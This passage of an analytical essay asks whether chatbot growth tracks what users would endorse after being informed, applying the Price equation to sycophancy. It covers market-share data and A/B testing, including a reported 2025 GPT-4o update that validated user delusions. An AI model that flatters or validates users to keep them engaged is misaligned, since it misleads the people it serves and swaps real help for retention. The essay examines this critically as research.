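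Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, while the experiments in which people rated flattering answers more highly compared flattery with disapproval. Both results could be true, because people may like some flattery but not want more than they already get.

This is good evidence against the claim that users are pushing AI towards ever more flattery, but it doesn't show that they would endorse the current amount. If selection has already brought assistants to the level of flattery that keeps the most users, the covariance between flattery and growth could be close to zero while the gap between adoption and endorsement stays large. The comparison of models also gives every model equal weight, because it measures the trait in the Price equation but not each model's share of users. The average user could therefore be getting more flattery even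 if the average model isn't becoming more flattering.

### Changing the standard afterwards

In the example with three assistants, average informed endorsement falls. Suppose researchers also measure reflective endorsement, by asking users after a month's thought, and get 0.8 for the agreeable assistant, 0.7 for the balanced one and 0.5 for the candid one. The covariance is now 0.744 − 0.70 = +0.044, so average reflective endorsement rises from 70% to 74.4%. A critic and an admirer can therefore report opposite results, both calculated correctly, by choosing different measures of endorsement.

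If people can choose the standard after seeing the results, they can nearly always find support for the claim that unwanted AI spreads. Suppose growth has nothing to do with what users want, and a critic has five standards, each equally likely to give a positive or a negative covariance. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one is negative is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real standards overlap, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be high. Idealised preference allows even more freedom because a critic can keep adjusting it.

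A result sometimes gives people a good reason to change their minds about the standard. A critic might learn from users' comments that the facts he showed them were irrelevant to what they use the assistant for. He can then propose a better list of facts, but the claim based on it is new and must be tested with new data. He should still report that the old claim failed. Publishing the plan in advance, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, lets other people check whether he reported the failure.

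### Does growth go with endorsement?

No field data found so far link the growth of AI systems to how many of their users would endorse them after learning the facts or thinking it over. Several sources contain part of what a study of that link would need.

*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 44% of American adults ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude. These figures don't measure growth, and a large lead may have built up years ago. On growth, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini. *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Claude was gaining users too.

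Evidence that people are moving to the assistants that satisfy their users most would count against the claim that unwanted AI is spreading. Gemini's first place in the ACSI survey and Claude's in YouGov's don't establish this, because the argument uses a different survey for each company, picked after the event. Satisfaction is also different from informed endorsement.

Adoption may also partly determine ratings. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active chatbot users, mostly through online technology communities. Far more of them used ChatGPT than Claude or DeepSeek, but satisfaction ratings for the three were statistically indistinguishable. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. The first group may have stayed because they liked it, or they may like it because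 they are used to it. If they like it because they are used to it, growth has influenced the measure of endorsement, and a positive covariance between the two would be partly circular.

One test is to compare how fast AI models spread with how people rate them when they don't know which model they are judging. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models, which anyone can download. In the year to March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models grew about twelvefold and those of American models about fourfold. The report also uses ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one there in December 2024 and stayed ahead, though by much less than in downloads. Both measures therefore moved in favor of Chinese models. But people voting quickly between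 two answers may reward flattery, and automated systems account for some of the downloads.

The best field data on selection come from Zhang and colleagues, who measured each model's capability with benchmark tests that don't depend on its sales. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen, after adjusting for price and other features. They used this estimate to predict how fast leading versions would lose share in twelve kinds of use, such as programming, finance and trivia. The predictions were about right on average, even for versions released after the period covered by the data behind the estimate. But they were clearly wrong for translation, where leading versions didn't lose share at all.

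That selection claim was falsifiable, and it failed in one area. A similar study could replace the benchmark score with informed endorsement. It would need to look at different customers, because the buyers on OpenRouter are mostly application developers, whose users may want something else.

AI companies are best placed to collect the missing data, because they already run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to random groups of users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates this way implicitly optimises models for keeping users, and proposes checking whether models keep them by means other than being helpful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that one version of an April 2025 GPT-4o update did best in A/B tests because users returned more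 often, although the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic. OpenAI later acknowledged that the tests had seemed to show that users liked the update, while some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

The testers had doubts, but nobody seems to have measured what users would endorse. The company could have shown a random sample of users from each group examples of how both versions responded to bad ideas, then asked them a week later which version they wanted to keep. Before deciding which version to release, it would then have known both how much each one grew and how many of the sampled users wanted to keep it.
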